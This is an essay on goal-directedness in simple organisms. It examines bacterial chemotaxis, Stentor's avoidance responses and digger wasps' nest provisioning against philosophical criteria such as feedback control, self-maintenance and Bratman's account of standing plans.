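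## Single cells: how a bacterium and a Stentor stay on course

The swimming of *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, is among the best understood behaviours of any organism. Biologists have identified the proteins that produce it and timed the steps. Hoffmeyer thinks the word "goal" adds something to the chemical explanation. If he is right, this behaviour is a good case for finding out what it adds.

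### How *E. coli* climbs a gradient

*E. coli* swims by turning several long filaments, each with its own rotary motor. While all the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a movement called a run. When one or more motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot, then sets off in a new and largely random direction. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells with a microscope that moved to keep them in focus. In a uniform solution, the cells swam at about 14 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) a second. On average, a run lasted 0.86 seconds, a tumble lasted 0.14 seconds, and a tumble changed the cell's direction by 68 degrees.

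The cell cannot turn towards a chemical, but it can delay its next tumble. If the concentration of an attractant has risen during a run, the motors become less likely to reverse, so runs that happen to lead up the gradient last longer. Berg and Brown found that runs down the gradient were about as long as runs with no gradient.

This requires the cell to compare concentrations, and Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed in the same year that it compares them over time. They suddenly mixed *Salmonella* bacteria, which swim in the same way, into a solution with more attractant. The new concentration was the same on every side, so a cell that compared its front with its rear would have detected no difference. The cells nevertheless stopped tumbling, and only gradually returned to normal. Later measurements on *E. coli* showed that the motors respond to the difference between the concentration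 over the last second or so and the concentration over the three seconds before that. A much longer memory would be useless, because collisions with water molecules turn a swimming cell off course within about ten seconds.

A small bias in run length is enough to carry the cell up the gradient, as a rough calculation shows. If runs up the gradient last 1.2 seconds and runs down it stay at 0.86, a run up covers about 17 micrometres and a run down about 12, so one of each leaves the cell 4.8 micrometres ahead. With two tumbles, this takes 1.2 + 0.86 + 2 × 0.14 = 2.34 seconds, so the cell gains about 2 micrometres a second. Most runs cross the gradient at an angle, which on average halves the gain. The cell therefore climbs at about 1 micrometre a second, with half of its runs leading down the gradient. It takes some 16 minutes to climb a millimetre, a distance it could swim in a straight line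 in 71 seconds.

The memory is stored in the receptors, proteins in the cell's membrane that bind the attractant. Active receptors promote tumbling by starting a chain of reactions that makes the motors reverse. Attractant molecules make the receptors less active. If nothing else happened, a cell in a rich solution would stop tumbling altogether, and its receptors could not detect any further rise in attractant. A slower process prevents this, in which one enzyme makes the receptors more active again by attaching small chemical tags, called methyl groups, and another enzyme removes the tags.

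Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler published an influential model of this process in 1997. In its simplest form, the first enzyme adds methyl groups at a constant rate *V*, and the second removes them only from active receptors, at a rate *ka* that is proportional to the receptors' activity *a*. The level of methylation *m* then changes as

d*m*/d*t* = *V* − *ka* = *k*(*a*₀ − *a*), where *a*₀ = *V*/*k*.

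Methylation stops changing only when the activity equals *a*₀, and *a*₀ does not depend on how much attractant there is. Adding up the changes over time gives

*m*(*t*) = *m*(0) + *k* ∫₀ᵗ (*a*₀ − *a*) d*t*′.

Engineers call this integral feedback, because the correction depends on the accumulated error. Cruise control uses the same principle to hold a car's speed on a long hill. Uri Alon and colleagues tested the model in 1999 by making cells produce very different amounts of the methylating enzyme. This changed the cells' resting rate of tumbling and the time they took to adapt, but after a sudden rise in attractant they still returned accurately to their own resting rate.

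Suppose the activity is *a* = *m* − *c*, where *c* is the effect of the attractant, and take the illustrative values *a*₀ = 0.3 and *k* = 0.1 per second. A sudden increase of 0.2 in *c* lowers the activity from 0.3 to 0.1, and the cell runs for longer. Methylation then rises, which raises the activity to 0.23 after 10 seconds and 0.29 after 30. By then *m* has risen by almost 0.2, so the methyl groups carry a record of the new concentration, and the cell tumbles about as often as it did before.

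### Food, attractant or receptor activity

Experiments that Julius Adler published in 1969 make it hard to argue that a bacterium swimming towards a chemical is looking for food. He placed a thin glass tube containing a chemical in a suspension of *E. coli*, and after about an hour counted the bacteria that had swum inside. Mutants that could not metabolise the sugar galactose still gathered in tubes of galactose. Normal cells gathered in tubes of fucose, which resembles galactose but is almost useless to them. They did not gather in tubes of glycerol, which they can live on. Other mutants could use galactose but no longer swam towards it.

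*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, a philosophical paper on whether organisms are agents, summarises what attracts and repels *E. coli*. The amino acids serine and leucine act through the same type of receptor, but the cell swims towards serine and away from leucine. Across many compounds, the strength of the attraction is only loosely related to how well the bacteria grow on the compound. Chemotaxis, or movement along chemical gradients, may also help bacteria spread into new territory, which would benefit them even where there is no food along the way.

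The concentration of certain chemicals controls the bacterium's movement, as light did for Wright's plankton. Food explains why selection favoured the behaviour, so it belongs to the function rather than the goal. One could still say that the goal is food and that fucose fools the bacterium, as the loudspeaker fooled the crickets, but the cells in the fucose tube get no nourishment from it and have no tendency to leave.

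All the attractants work by lowering receptor activity, the one quantity for which the cell has a set point. A biochemist might go one step further and say that the bacterium's goal is to keep this activity at its set point, *a*₀, but climbing moves the activity away from *a*₀. In the model above, if *c* rises at a steady rate *r*, as it does for a cell that keeps climbing, the activity settles at *a*₀ − *r*/*k* and stays there for as long as the climb continues. A cell drifting in plain water has its activity exactly at *a*₀, so it would meet the proposed goal without climbing at all. The feedback loop keeps the receptors sensitive, and the cell climbs because the loop works with a delay.

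That leaves the attractants as the best candidate for the goal. But nothing behind *E. coli*'s receptors is specific to an attractant such as galactose, just as nothing in Dennett's thermostat is specific to warmth. Researchers have built hybrid receptors that make *E. coli* swim towards chemicals it normally ignores, and the rest of the machinery works as before.

### The feedback criterion

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow described a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. They proposed that behaviour is purposeful in the full sense, or teleological, when it is guided by feedback. Signals from the goal correct the behaviour along the way, so that the remaining error controls the next movement. Their example of a machine that behaves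 this way was a target-seeking torpedo. They did not count a snake's strike as teleological, because it is over too quickly to be corrected.

Rosenblueth and his colleagues also ranked feedback by how much prediction it involves. They wrote that an amoeba merely follows the source it responds to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be.

A homing torpedo raises the same question as the bacterium. In 1943 the German navy introduced a torpedo that detected the sound of a ship's propellers through underwater microphones and steered towards it. The Allies towed noisemakers behind their ships in response, and the torpedoes steered towards those instead. The torpedo's goal could be described as the ship, the noise, or a state in which the sound is equally loud on both sides. Its designers wanted it to hit ships, but an Allied captain had to know that it steered by sound. The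 feedback criterion does not determine which of the three is the goal.

*E. coli* meets the criterion only loosely. Its course depends on signals from its surroundings, and it recovers when knocked off course. But it compares the present with the recent past, whereas the torpedo compares its heading with the direction of a target. No concentration of serine serves as the endpoint that Mayr required. The cells' response to oxygen comes closer to meeting that requirement. Both too little and too much oxygen repel them, so they gather at an intermediate level and return to it from either side.

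Any such criterion must exclude the marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Rosenblueth and his colleagues confined purpose to active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy. This excludes the marble, which moves only because someone lifted or pushed it. The restriction is not quite enough, however, because a clockwork toy car running along a gutter supplies its own energy. After a nudge it too returns to the lowest line, although only the shape of the gutter steers it.

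The cases cannot be distinguished by their equations of motion either. Near the bottom of a bowl filled with syrup, a marble at distance *x* from the lowest point moves according to d*x*/d*t* = −*kx*. A room with a good thermostat returns to its set temperature by the same equation, with *x* as the temperature error. The thermostat differs from the marble in that one part registers the error and another acts on it, so a fault can disconnect them. Geneticists have produced this fault in *E. coli*. Mutants that lack CheY, the protein that carries the signal from the receptors to the motors, swim at full speed but never tumble and cannot climb a gradient. No corresponding fault could remove a marble's sensitivity to the slope while leaving its weight.

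Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, object to the marble on other grounds. In dynamical systems theory, the bottom of the bowl is an attractor, a state towards which the system tends from many starting points. If goals were simply attractors, a system could never fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die. They also point out that people stop pursuing a goal once they reach it, whereas the bottom of the bowl keeps attracting the marble.

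The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the feedback criterion in 1950, arguing that its definition of a goal was so wide that almost anything would satisfy it. A clock that runs for years and then breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve meets the definition, because it reaches a final condition with a definite relation in time to another event, but nobody would call breaking down its purpose. Requiring feedback excludes the clock, since nothing guides it towards midnight.

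Taylor's other main objection is harder to answer. People look for things that do not exist, such as the philosopher's stone, or for matches that are not in the drawer. The missing matches send out no signals, so feedback from them cannot guide the search. The same problem arises for *E. coli*, which runs and tumbles in water with no attractant just as it would before entering a gradient. On the 1943 criterion, the cell seeks nothing in plain water and begins to seek something when the first attractant molecules reach it, although nothing in the cell has changed until then.

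The usual reply to Taylor is that the searcher has a representation of the matches and compares what he finds with it. This lets the search for matches count as goal-directed, but only by adding to the criterion an inner state that behaviour alone does not reveal. *E. coli* has an inner record of how much attractant it met in the past few seconds but, as far as anyone knows, no record of a target amount.

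The *Deliberation Model* paper raises a different objection, that feedback cannot distinguish an agent from a well-designed mechanism. Any feedback loop can be written as a program, and natural selection may have produced this one. If so, the organism would no more cause its own behaviour than a robot lawnmower does. The paper proposes looking instead at situations where inherited responses conflict and selection has not settled which should prevail. A feeding gazelle that sees a lion approaching, for example, must weigh food against safety. *E. coli* faces such a conflict when an attractant and a repellent are both present, and it has been known to pause.

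Part of this argument rests on a result in computer science. For some problems in which an agent has incomplete information about its situation, no algorithm can find the best course of action in every case. The paper infers that there may be no set of commands that determines what an organism in such a situation will do. But the result is about finding the best policy, and an organism can get by with a fairly good one. *E. coli* has very incomplete information about its situation, and a rule about when to tumble works well enough. Besides, the complaint is about who deserves credit for the behaviour, and a torpedo still turns when the ship does, even though its designers deserve the credit for its steering.

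### A cell that changes its response

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped single cell, just large enough to see with the naked eye. It attaches its narrow end to a bit of algae with a holdfast of mucus. At the wide end, rows of beating hairs called cilia draw a whirl of water and food towards the mouth. In the early twentieth century, the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings experimented on it by releasing a fine stream of carmine, a powdered red dye, at its mouth.

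At first the cell did not react and swallowed some of the grains. Then it bent to one side, out of the stream. If the carmine kept coming after several such bends, it briefly reversed its cilia, which pushed the water and the grains away from the mouth. When the grains still kept coming, the cell contracted into its tube, stayed there for about half a minute and came out again. If it then met carmine, it contracted again at once. After a number of contractions it tore itself loose and swam off to settle somewhere else.

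Jennings reasoned that since the carmine and the cell's outward situation stayed the same, any change in the response must have come from a change inside the cell. This was an argument against Loeb's tropisms. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* describes the two men as agreeing that the behaviour of animals is continuous with that of simpler organisms. Jennings, however, looked for the sensory and motor mechanisms that produce behaviour, and expected the mechanisms in animals to be elaborate versions of those in single cells.

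In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), Jennings also defended the use of psychological words for such creatures. He wrote that if an amoeba were as big as a dog, people would attribute hunger, desire and pain to it for the same reason they attribute them to the dog. Doing so helps them predict and control the dog's behaviour, and it helps an investigator watching an amoeba through a microscope in the same way, though less. He added that if amoebas were the size of whales, attributing such states to them might save someone's life. He did not claim that amoebas are conscious, and he thought that observation and experiment could neither confirm nor refute any statement about consciousness in animals.

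This anticipates Dennett's intentional stance by more than sixty years and is open to the same doubts. People would credit a whale-sized amoeba with desires for much the same reason that Heider and Simmel's viewers credited a cardboard triangle with jealousy. The test is whether the attribution still predicts behaviour when conditions change.

For most of the century, biologists did not believe the Stentor results. Two psychologists, Reynierse and Walsh, reported in 1967 that they could not reproduce them. They had used *Stentor coeruleus* because they could not obtain *S. roeseli*. *S. coeruleus* much prefers to swim, and it swam off as soon as they released the carmine.

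Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, went back to the right species, using cells collected from a pond near Manchester. Carmine rarely provoked a reaction. They tried alumina, glass and sand before finding that plastic beads two micrometres across worked. The liquid containing the beads also contained a little sodium azide, a poison. They released the beads in pulses from a glass needle near the cell's mouth and filmed the result. They gave each new pulse when the cell seemed to have come to rest, so the number and timing of pulses differed from cell to cell.

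The 57 recordings contain every response that Jennings described, but few cells went through the whole series in order. One cell contracted after the first pulse. After the second, it altered its ciliary beat, contracted twice, altered the beat again and contracted twice more. After the third, it showed all four responses and left. Dexter and colleagues therefore looked for an order across the whole sample. Of the roughly 70 cells, 44 detached on film, and all 44 had contracted first. Thirty of the 44 had also bent away or altered their ciliary beat before detaching. Among cells that both contracted and showed one of these two milder responses, the milder response came first in 40 of 44 cases. If the two orders were equally likely, it would come first in about 22.

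The recordings are good evidence that the mild responses tend to come before the drastic ones, but weaker evidence that the cell tries one remedy, finds that it has failed and turns to the next. Dexter and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether a cell was responding to the arrival of a pulse, to its length or to a build-up of the azide over several pulses. If the irritation was building up, three or four fixed thresholds, with the gentlest response at the lowest, would produce the same order. The researchers also did not set aside time to film each cell undisturbed. They did check what the cells were doing before the first pulse, and found one of the four behaviours on 10 of 70 occasions, nearly always bending or a change in the cilia.

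The most surprising finding concerns the last step. Dexter and colleagues plotted the proportion of cells still attached after each successive contraction, and it fell by half each time. With *p* as the probability of detaching after a contraction, the proportion left after *k* contractions is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the best fit gave

*p* = 1 − e^(−0.689) = 0.50.

The cell behaves as if it tossed a coin after every contraction, regardless of earlier tosses. If it left because contracting had not worked, it should become more likely to leave with every failure, and it does not seem to. The pattern is not conclusive, because it comes from 44 cells pooled together, and differences between cells could hide a rising tendency to leave within each one. The analysis also leaves out cells that did not detach on film, including one that contracted 20 times after a single pulse. Still, although Dexter and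 colleagues write that the organism "changes its mind" about its response, their figures suggest that it chooses between contracting and leaving without any memory of earlier contractions.

They suggest that the order may help the cell avoid giving up a good feeding place. In such a place, the cell loses little by bending and a great deal by leaving, so selection would favour bending first. This explains what the sequence is for, and a set of thresholds could produce it.

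Stentors keep some record of what has happened to them. *S. coeruleus* contracts when something taps its dish, but stops after repeated taps. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that drugs which block protein production speed up this learning, the opposite of their usual effect in animals. Whether a single cell can also learn to connect two events is less certain. Attempts to show this in other single-celled organisms repeatedly failed to replicate, though the magazine Refractor has reported on a preprint that claims to show it in Stentor. Even connecting two events would be less than learning what an action leads to, which an animal would need to do to choose the action for its result.

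### Goals wherever they help

Like Jennings, the contemporary developmental biologist Michael Levin appeals to prediction and control, and he applies the idea to cells, tissues and machines. *From reinforcement learning to agency* (Seifert, Sealander and colleagues, 2024), which Levin co-authored, treats how much agency a system has as an empirical question. The answer depends on which model lets an observer predict and control the system most efficiently. The paper arranges systems along a scale of "persuadability". To change what a mechanical clock does, one has to alter its parts. For a thermostat, changing the setting is enough, while a dog can be influenced with rewards and a person perhaps with an argument. An agent's sophistication depends on the size, in space and time, of the largest goal it can work towards.

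Their best examples come from the growth of bodies. In one experiment, biologists scrambled the faces of tadpoles so that the eyes and jaws started in the wrong places. The organs moved along unusual routes and stopped when they had formed a largely normal frog's face. Newts with abnormally large cells build kidney tubules of the normal width from fewer cells, and when the cells are enormous, a single one bends round to form the tube. Both cases show plasticity, and experiments on planarian flatworms also show control. These worms normally regrow a lost head, but a temporary change to the electrical pattern across their tissues makes them regrow two, after this injury and after later ones, with no change to their genes. The experimenters appear to have altered something like a setting without altering the machinery that carries it out.

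If a stored pattern determines what a flatworm's body builds, so that changing the pattern changes what it builds, the flatworm provides a stronger case for a represented goal than *E. coli* or Stentor does. Experiments can test this claim because it is about what is inside the flatworm, so it does not depend on the more permissive principle that goal language is justified wherever it is useful.

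An awkward consequence of that principle is that the most useful description depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who knows nothing about receptors does well to treat *E. coli* as wanting food, but would wrongly predict the results of Adler's experiments with fucose and glycerol. Someone who treats it as wanting certain sugars and amino acids does better. A biochemist with a model of the receptors does better still, can predict how the mutants will behave, and doesn't need to attribute wants. As knowledge grew, the bacterium would have moved down the scale of persuadability without changing. Seifert and colleagues accept that their estimates depend on the observer. Dennett would add that the pattern is there whether or not anyone uses it, and this seems right for the climb as a whole. The description "it moves up gradients of serine" holds for countless different sequences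 of runs and tumbles, and a list of molecular events would not show what those sequences have in common.

But that description is already simple, and adding "it wants serine" predicts nothing further. If a cell wanted serine, we would normally expect other behaviour, such as working round an obstacle to reach serine it had met before, or ignoring serine when it had plenty. A cell tumbles at its usual rate both in a rich, uniform solution and in plain water, so that rate is not evidence of contentment.

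### Goals that belong to the system

Others think prediction is the wrong test for goals, because torpedoes and thermostats pass it even though their targets come from the people who built them. On the organisational view, a system has goals of its own only if it maintains itself. Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich argued in 2017 that organisms differ from feedback devices because their activity helps to produce the conditions they depend on. *E. coli* builds the motors that carry it to nutrients, and uses the nutrients to build more motors. A torpedo does nothing to maintain itself, and explodes if it reaches its target.

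This gives a standard for error that does not depend on evolutionary history or on an observer's interests. The heart should pump at a certain rate because the other organs rely on it, and the heart in turn relies on them. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax that feeds it. Barandiaran and Rama would exclude it because living systems make their own parts and set up their own boundary.

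They extend the idea to behaviour, though mainly with nervous systems and muscles in mind. They think behaviour is most revealing just after an action has failed. An agent with a goal may adjust what it did, try a different means, or give up and turn to something else that fits its wider aims. For example, someone who finds no ginger ale in the fridge looks in the pantry and then goes to the shop. Repeating the same act regardless of the result, like a faulty washing machine that keeps running the same programme, is evidence against a goal, as is carrying on after success.

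*E. coli* does poorly by these standards. It repeats one manoeuvre throughout its life, and no state counts as success. Stentor looks better because it moves through several responses and stops once it has got away. But if the thresholds explain the order of its responses and a coin toss explains its departure, the cell does not switch responses because the last one failed. An experimenter could test this by stopping the pulses for some cells as soon as they bend and continuing them for others, with the same total dose for both groups. If only the dose matters, both groups should be equally ready to contract at the next pulse, but if the outcome matters, the cells whose bending seemed to stop the pulses should bend again.

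Linking goals to self-maintenance also has difficulties, because some of the clearest examples of end-directed behaviour in nature do not maintain the animal. Uexküll's tick drops from the mammal, lays her eggs and dies, and a salmon wears itself out on the way to the stream where it will spawn. A defender of the view could count the offspring as part of the self-maintaining system, but the standard would then be the continuation of a line of descent, and it would no longer be clear how the view differs from the evolutionary account of function it was meant to replace.

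On the organisational view, Barandiaran and Rama also deny that an artefact has purposes in their sense, however flexibly it behaves, though they allow that it can be directed towards ends that other people have set for it. They may be right about whose goal it is, but this doesn't help a captain predict whether an acoustic torpedo will follow his ship or the noisemaker.

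## The digger wasp: fixed routine or standing plan

An animal gives little sign of having a goal if it repeats an act regardless of the result. The standard example is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The female digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to the entrance. She leaves it there while she goes inside, apparently to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the usual version of the story, an experimenter moved the cricket forty times, and she went back inside every time.

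The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in a popular book about the brain in 1963 and compared the wasp's behaviour to computer subroutines. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted him in *Scientific American* and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. Dennett used the story repeatedly from 1973, most prominently in a book on free will, where he considered the fear that people are sphexish too, only less obviously.

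### What the cricket test found

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the entomologist Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times, and the other wasps he tested in that colony repeated the routine just as persistently. But in a second colony, some distance away, the wasps began to take the cricket straight in, the first of them after two or three moves. The next day, in a third place, the wasp repeated the routine every time. Fabre concluded that the wasps that kept repeating it were the normal ones.

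Wooldridge's source was probably a 1931 biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. Right after the forty repetitions, the book describes a different result obtained by the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham. Their wasp, from an American species of *Sphex*, stopped making the extra visit after about four repetitions on two of the days they tested her, and after seven on another. Wooldridge left out this result and Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check.

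The biologist Jane Brockmann published the most thorough test in 1985. She tested 31 wasps of the Peckhams' species, putting each wasp's prey in 15 different positions, in random order, up to 8 centimetres from the entrance. Twelve wasps went back inside all 15 times. Ten stopped repeating this and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. So the repetition is common, but almost as many wasps stopped and pulled the prey in as continued to the end.

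The repeated visit may also serve a purpose. Walter Teschner, who studied several species in the 1950s, noticed that some wasps use it to turn round inside the burrow, so that they come out head first and can grab the prey. Brockmann thought that going back in was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck in the tunnel. If the visit puts the wasp in position to pull the prey in, she would need to repeat it each time the prey is moved.

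Teschner also watched a wasp on a steep slope whose caterpillar got away from her six times while she was turning round. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the hole and braked it with her legs as she turned. Changing method after a failure is what Barandiaran and Rama would look for in an agent with a goal, but this was a single wasp, and her success on the seventh attempt may have been luck.

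Despite this, NC State University's *Case Study*, a teaching page on sand wasps, still presents Fabre's experiment as a clear illustration of innate behaviour. Even if every wasp had gone back inside forty times, the experiment would have shown only that one step in bringing home prey is fixed, because Fabre changed only the cricket's position, at one moment in the sequence. Testing whether anything organises a wasp's behaviour over a longer period requires a wasp with more activities to organise.

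### Several nests at once

The *Sphex* of the story stocks her burrow, closes it and never returns, but *Ammophila pubescens*, a wasp of sandy heaths, feeds her young over several days. She digs a short burrow, puts one paralysed caterpillar in it, lays an egg on the caterpillar and closes the entrance. She works on other nests for a few days, then comes back. If the egg has hatched, she brings more caterpillars before closing the nest for good.

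The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends and his future wife established this by marking wasps of a species they called *A. campestris* with dots of paint and watching a six-by-one-metre strip of heath from eight in the morning until six in the evening. *Waarnemingen over de levenswijze van de kleine rupsendooder* (Baerends and van Roon, 1938) gives the diary of a wasp they called R. On 13 July 1937 she looked into her nest K and began to dig a new one, M. The next day she took two caterpillars to K. On the 15th she put the first caterpillar in M and laid an egg on it, then visited K again and brought it two more caterpillars. It rained on the 16th and no wasps appeared. On the 17th she opened K, closed it and brought it three caterpillars. On the 18th she brought K its last caterpillar and started a third nest. That afternoon she opened M, closed it and came back an hour and a half later with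 a caterpillar.

A wasp could produce a record like this without keeping track of anything, by feeding any hungry larva she came across in a nest. Baerends and van Roon suspected that the visits without prey were inspections, but thought it far too early to say so without experiments.

### Changing what is in the nest

Baerends published those experiments in 1941, and *Het raadsel van de kleine rupsendooder* (Adriaanse and Baerends, 1944) summarises them. A wasp normally looks after each nest in three phases. In the first, she digs the nest, brings a caterpillar and lays the egg. The second begins with a visit without prey, after which she may bring one to three caterpillars. The third also begins with a visit without prey, after which she brings three to seven caterpillars and closes the nest. The visits without prey often happen at the start of a day.

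To get at the contents, Baerends replaced the real nest with one made of plaster, which he could open. The wasps accepted it as long as the surroundings of the entrance looked the same. He then altered what was inside. If the wasp's next visit was one without prey, the alteration changed what she did afterwards:

| Baerends's change | What the wasp did after her inspection |
|---|---|
| Took out the larva, or put an egg in its place | Brought no food to that nest |
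| Put a larva in place of the egg | Sometimes began feeding unusually early; an old larva set off the third phase, so that she skipped the second |
| Took out the stored caterpillars | In many cases brought more than he had ever seen a wasp bring to an undisturbed nest |
| Added caterpillars | Often stopped feeding unusually early |
| Put in a cocoon, or a larva spinning one | Closed the nest for good |

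The same alterations had no effect if the next visit was one with prey. A wasp whose larva was gone would bring four caterpillars one after another and then close the nest for good, even when Baerends took each caterpillar away after she had delivered it. A single inspection at the start of a phase therefore set off the whole phase and determined how much food she would bring. Only another visit without prey could change that. The one exception was when she arrived with the caterpillar on which she was going to lay her egg. The nest's contents did influence her then, but a wasp would not normally find a larva in the nest at that point.

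The 1944 summary doesn't give the number of wasps or nests, and its "often" and "in many cases" could cover a lot of variation. Its strength is that the same change had an effect at one time and not at another. A difference in what the wasp could sense can't explain this, because she also enters the chamber when she brings prey, often to clear out sand, and could have noticed then that the larva was missing.

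Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) supply some of the missing numbers for the same species in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*. They offered paralysed caterpillars to wasps at their burrows on two heaths in Dorset. Of 25 wasps about to inspect a nest, 22 refused the prey, while 21 of the 25 that had just inspected a nest, often less than a minute earlier, accepted it. On its own, this shows only that something about the visit makes a wasp ready to take prey. Opening the burrow might be enough to produce that result, but Baerends's alterations show that what the wasp finds inside matters.

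Oi and colleagues also measured gene activity in the brains of 34 wasps. The four wasps caught while inspecting differed most from the rest, with more activity in genes linked to learning and memory. Four is a small sample, though, and a difference in gene activity can't show what a wasp has learned or remembered.

### Which nest comes next

Baerends's experiments concern what a wasp does at one nest. In a field study published in *Current Biology* in 2025, Jeremy Field, Charlie Savill and William Foster examined how she chooses among several. They followed *A. pubescens* on a heath in Surrey, where females keep up to nine nests at a time, 4.8 on average. The nests lie in bare sand, often among hundreds belonging to other females. According to the University of Exeter, where Field works, only 1.5 per cent of 1,293 deliveries went to another female's nest. The researchers also replaced the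 plugs that close the entrances with ones made by other wasps. The magazine Cosmos reports that the owners still found their nests without hesitation, so they were probably relying on landmarks.

The wasps tended to feed their young in order of age, and in 81 per cent of cases chose the nest with the oldest offspring. A wasp choosing at random among three waiting nests would choose the oldest a third of the time. If a wasp found a larva dead, she put a new egg and caterpillar in the nest, which then went to the back of the queue. She made more mistakes when she had more offspring, or when a death had changed the order.

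The study's abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints in *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, separates what the wasps remember from what they look up. They could follow the order of age without first checking the nests again, so they must have been using memory. A second experiment gave a different answer. The researchers exchanged the first caterpillar for a larger one, and the mothers waited longer before bringing more, starting other offspring in the meantime. Here they relied on inspecting the nest again, and not on remembering the size of the caterpillar. (The university's press release quotes Field as saying that the wasps remember what they fed their young, which goes further than the abstract.)

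A wasp would not need a timetable of future visits to do this. She could keep a record of how long ago she laid in each nest and go to the one with the oldest record. Laying a replacement egg would renew the record and send that nest to the back of the queue. Leftover traces of the old record would also explain the mistakes after a death. How the wasps actually do it is still unknown, as Field says, but even this simple mechanism would be a lasting state that determines the order of several later acts.

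### Four conditions for a standing plan

The contrast between these wasps and the *Sphex* of the story suggests a criterion for attributing a standing plan. It is a reconstruction, put together from the wasp experiments and from work on human intention, and it has four parts:

1. One ordering of the system's acts lasts from one occasion to the next.
2. Later acts depend on it, so that a different ordering would have led to different acts.
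3. It survives disturbance.
4. The system revises it, but only under certain conditions.

The *Sphex* routine does not meet the first condition. Each step can be triggered by the situation the previous step produced. A cricket at the entrance prompts the wasp to go in, and a cricket out of place prompts her to fetch it, which puts it at the entrance again. Nothing has to carry over from one round to the next, and the wasps that eventually broke the loop are the ones that show some effect of the earlier rounds. The routine still has a plan in Uexküll's sense, because its steps fit each other and the prey, but the tick's behaviour also has a plan in this sense.

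*Ammophila* fits the conditions better. The order among her nests lasts for days, and Keijzer reports that the effect of one inspection can last into the next day. Baerends showed that later deliveries depend on what the wasp found, although he changed the nest and could only infer a change in the wasp. She also continued a phase despite disturbance, when he emptied the nest after her visit. R's return to nest K after a day of rain is weaker evidence, because she opened the nest before she resumed feeding and could have started afresh from what she found. The fourth condition fits best, since she changes course after a visit without prey and hardly ever at other times.

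Establishing this takes two experiments. Someone who changed the nest only before deliveries would see the wasp carry on regardless and would think of Fabre, while someone who changed it only before inspections would see her adjust sensibly to the needs of her young and might suppose that she always did so.

### Bratman's account of human plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman made stability central to human intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People settle some matters in advance because they have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate what they do now with what they and others will do later. Someone who decides on Monday to take Thursday's train to Leeds does not reconsider every few hours, but she does think again if she hears that the drivers are on strike. Her plan is incomplete, so she still has to work out details such as when to leave the house.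 It also rules out conflicting options, such as lunch in London on Thursday. A mere desire to be in Leeds would have none of these effects, because she would still have to weigh it against other considerations on Thursday morning.

Like this traveller, a wasp in the middle of a phase does not reconsider what to do, perhaps for a similar reason. Opening a nest to look inside takes time and can let in parasites. According to Field's abstract, mothers relied on memory where another look would have exposed their offspring to parasites, and looked again where the risk was lower.

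The rest of Bratman's account is harder to find in the wasp. The traveller works out the means to her end, and she makes a mistake if she also accepts the invitation to lunch. When Baerends put a larva in a nest where a wasp was about to lay, the wasp postponed laying and fed the larva first. This resolves the conflict between the two tasks rather well, but Adriaanse and Baerends attribute it to the strength of the stimulus, since a larva prompts feeding so strongly that laying has to wait. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the wasp compared the two tasks and saw that they conflicted.

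Bratman's idea has also been used in computing. In 1988 he, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed a design for artificial agents that have limited time to compute. The agent's existing plans screen out incompatible options before it considers them in detail, unless an option looks important enough to override the plan. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how firmly such an agent should keep to its plans, in a simulated grid where it scored by reaching holes that appeared and vanished. "Bold" agents finished each plan before making another, while "cautious" ones reconsidered after every step, which took time. The bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, and the cautious ones did better when it changed fast. Agents also did better if they dropped a plan as soon as the hole they were heading for vanished.

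These results give a reason for the fourth condition. A good planner reconsiders a plan when new information is likely to matter, because revising it constantly wastes effort and never revising it wastes more. The results don't show that the wasp times her inspections well, but they give us less reason to treat her failure to notice changes between inspections as stupidity.

### Washing machines and print queues

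Many machines may also meet a criterion that a wasp can meet. The clockwork timer of an old washing machine, for example, holds the order of washing, rinsing and spinning, and how far it has turned determines what the machine does next. If the power fails, the timer stays where it is and the machine later carries on from there. So it meets the first three conditions. Whether it meets the fourth depends on what has to do the revising. The timer is revised only when somebody turns the dial, so it fails if the system itself must do the revising in response to something it registers.

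Many newer washing machines would pass this test. They weigh the load at the start, set the length of the programme accordingly, and add a rinse if they detect too much foam. This is uncomfortably close to Baerends's wasp, which inspects the larva and its food at the start of a phase and then brings an amount that depends on what it found. *Ammophila* differs from the washing machine in having several nests to look after instead of one drum, but an office printer also handles several jobs. It keeps a queue of documents, prints them in the order they arrived and, if it stores the queue on a disk, resumes after a power cut. It can also drop a damaged document from the queue, and a new copy goes to the back.

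The criterion is useful because it picks out a kind of organisation that an experimenter can test for. Adding conditions to exclude the printer, such as requiring that a system has learned its ordering or maintains itself, would obscure this. A printer does have a standing order of work, and anyone who wants to know what it will print next should find out that order, but this doesn't imply that the printer wants the documents to come out.

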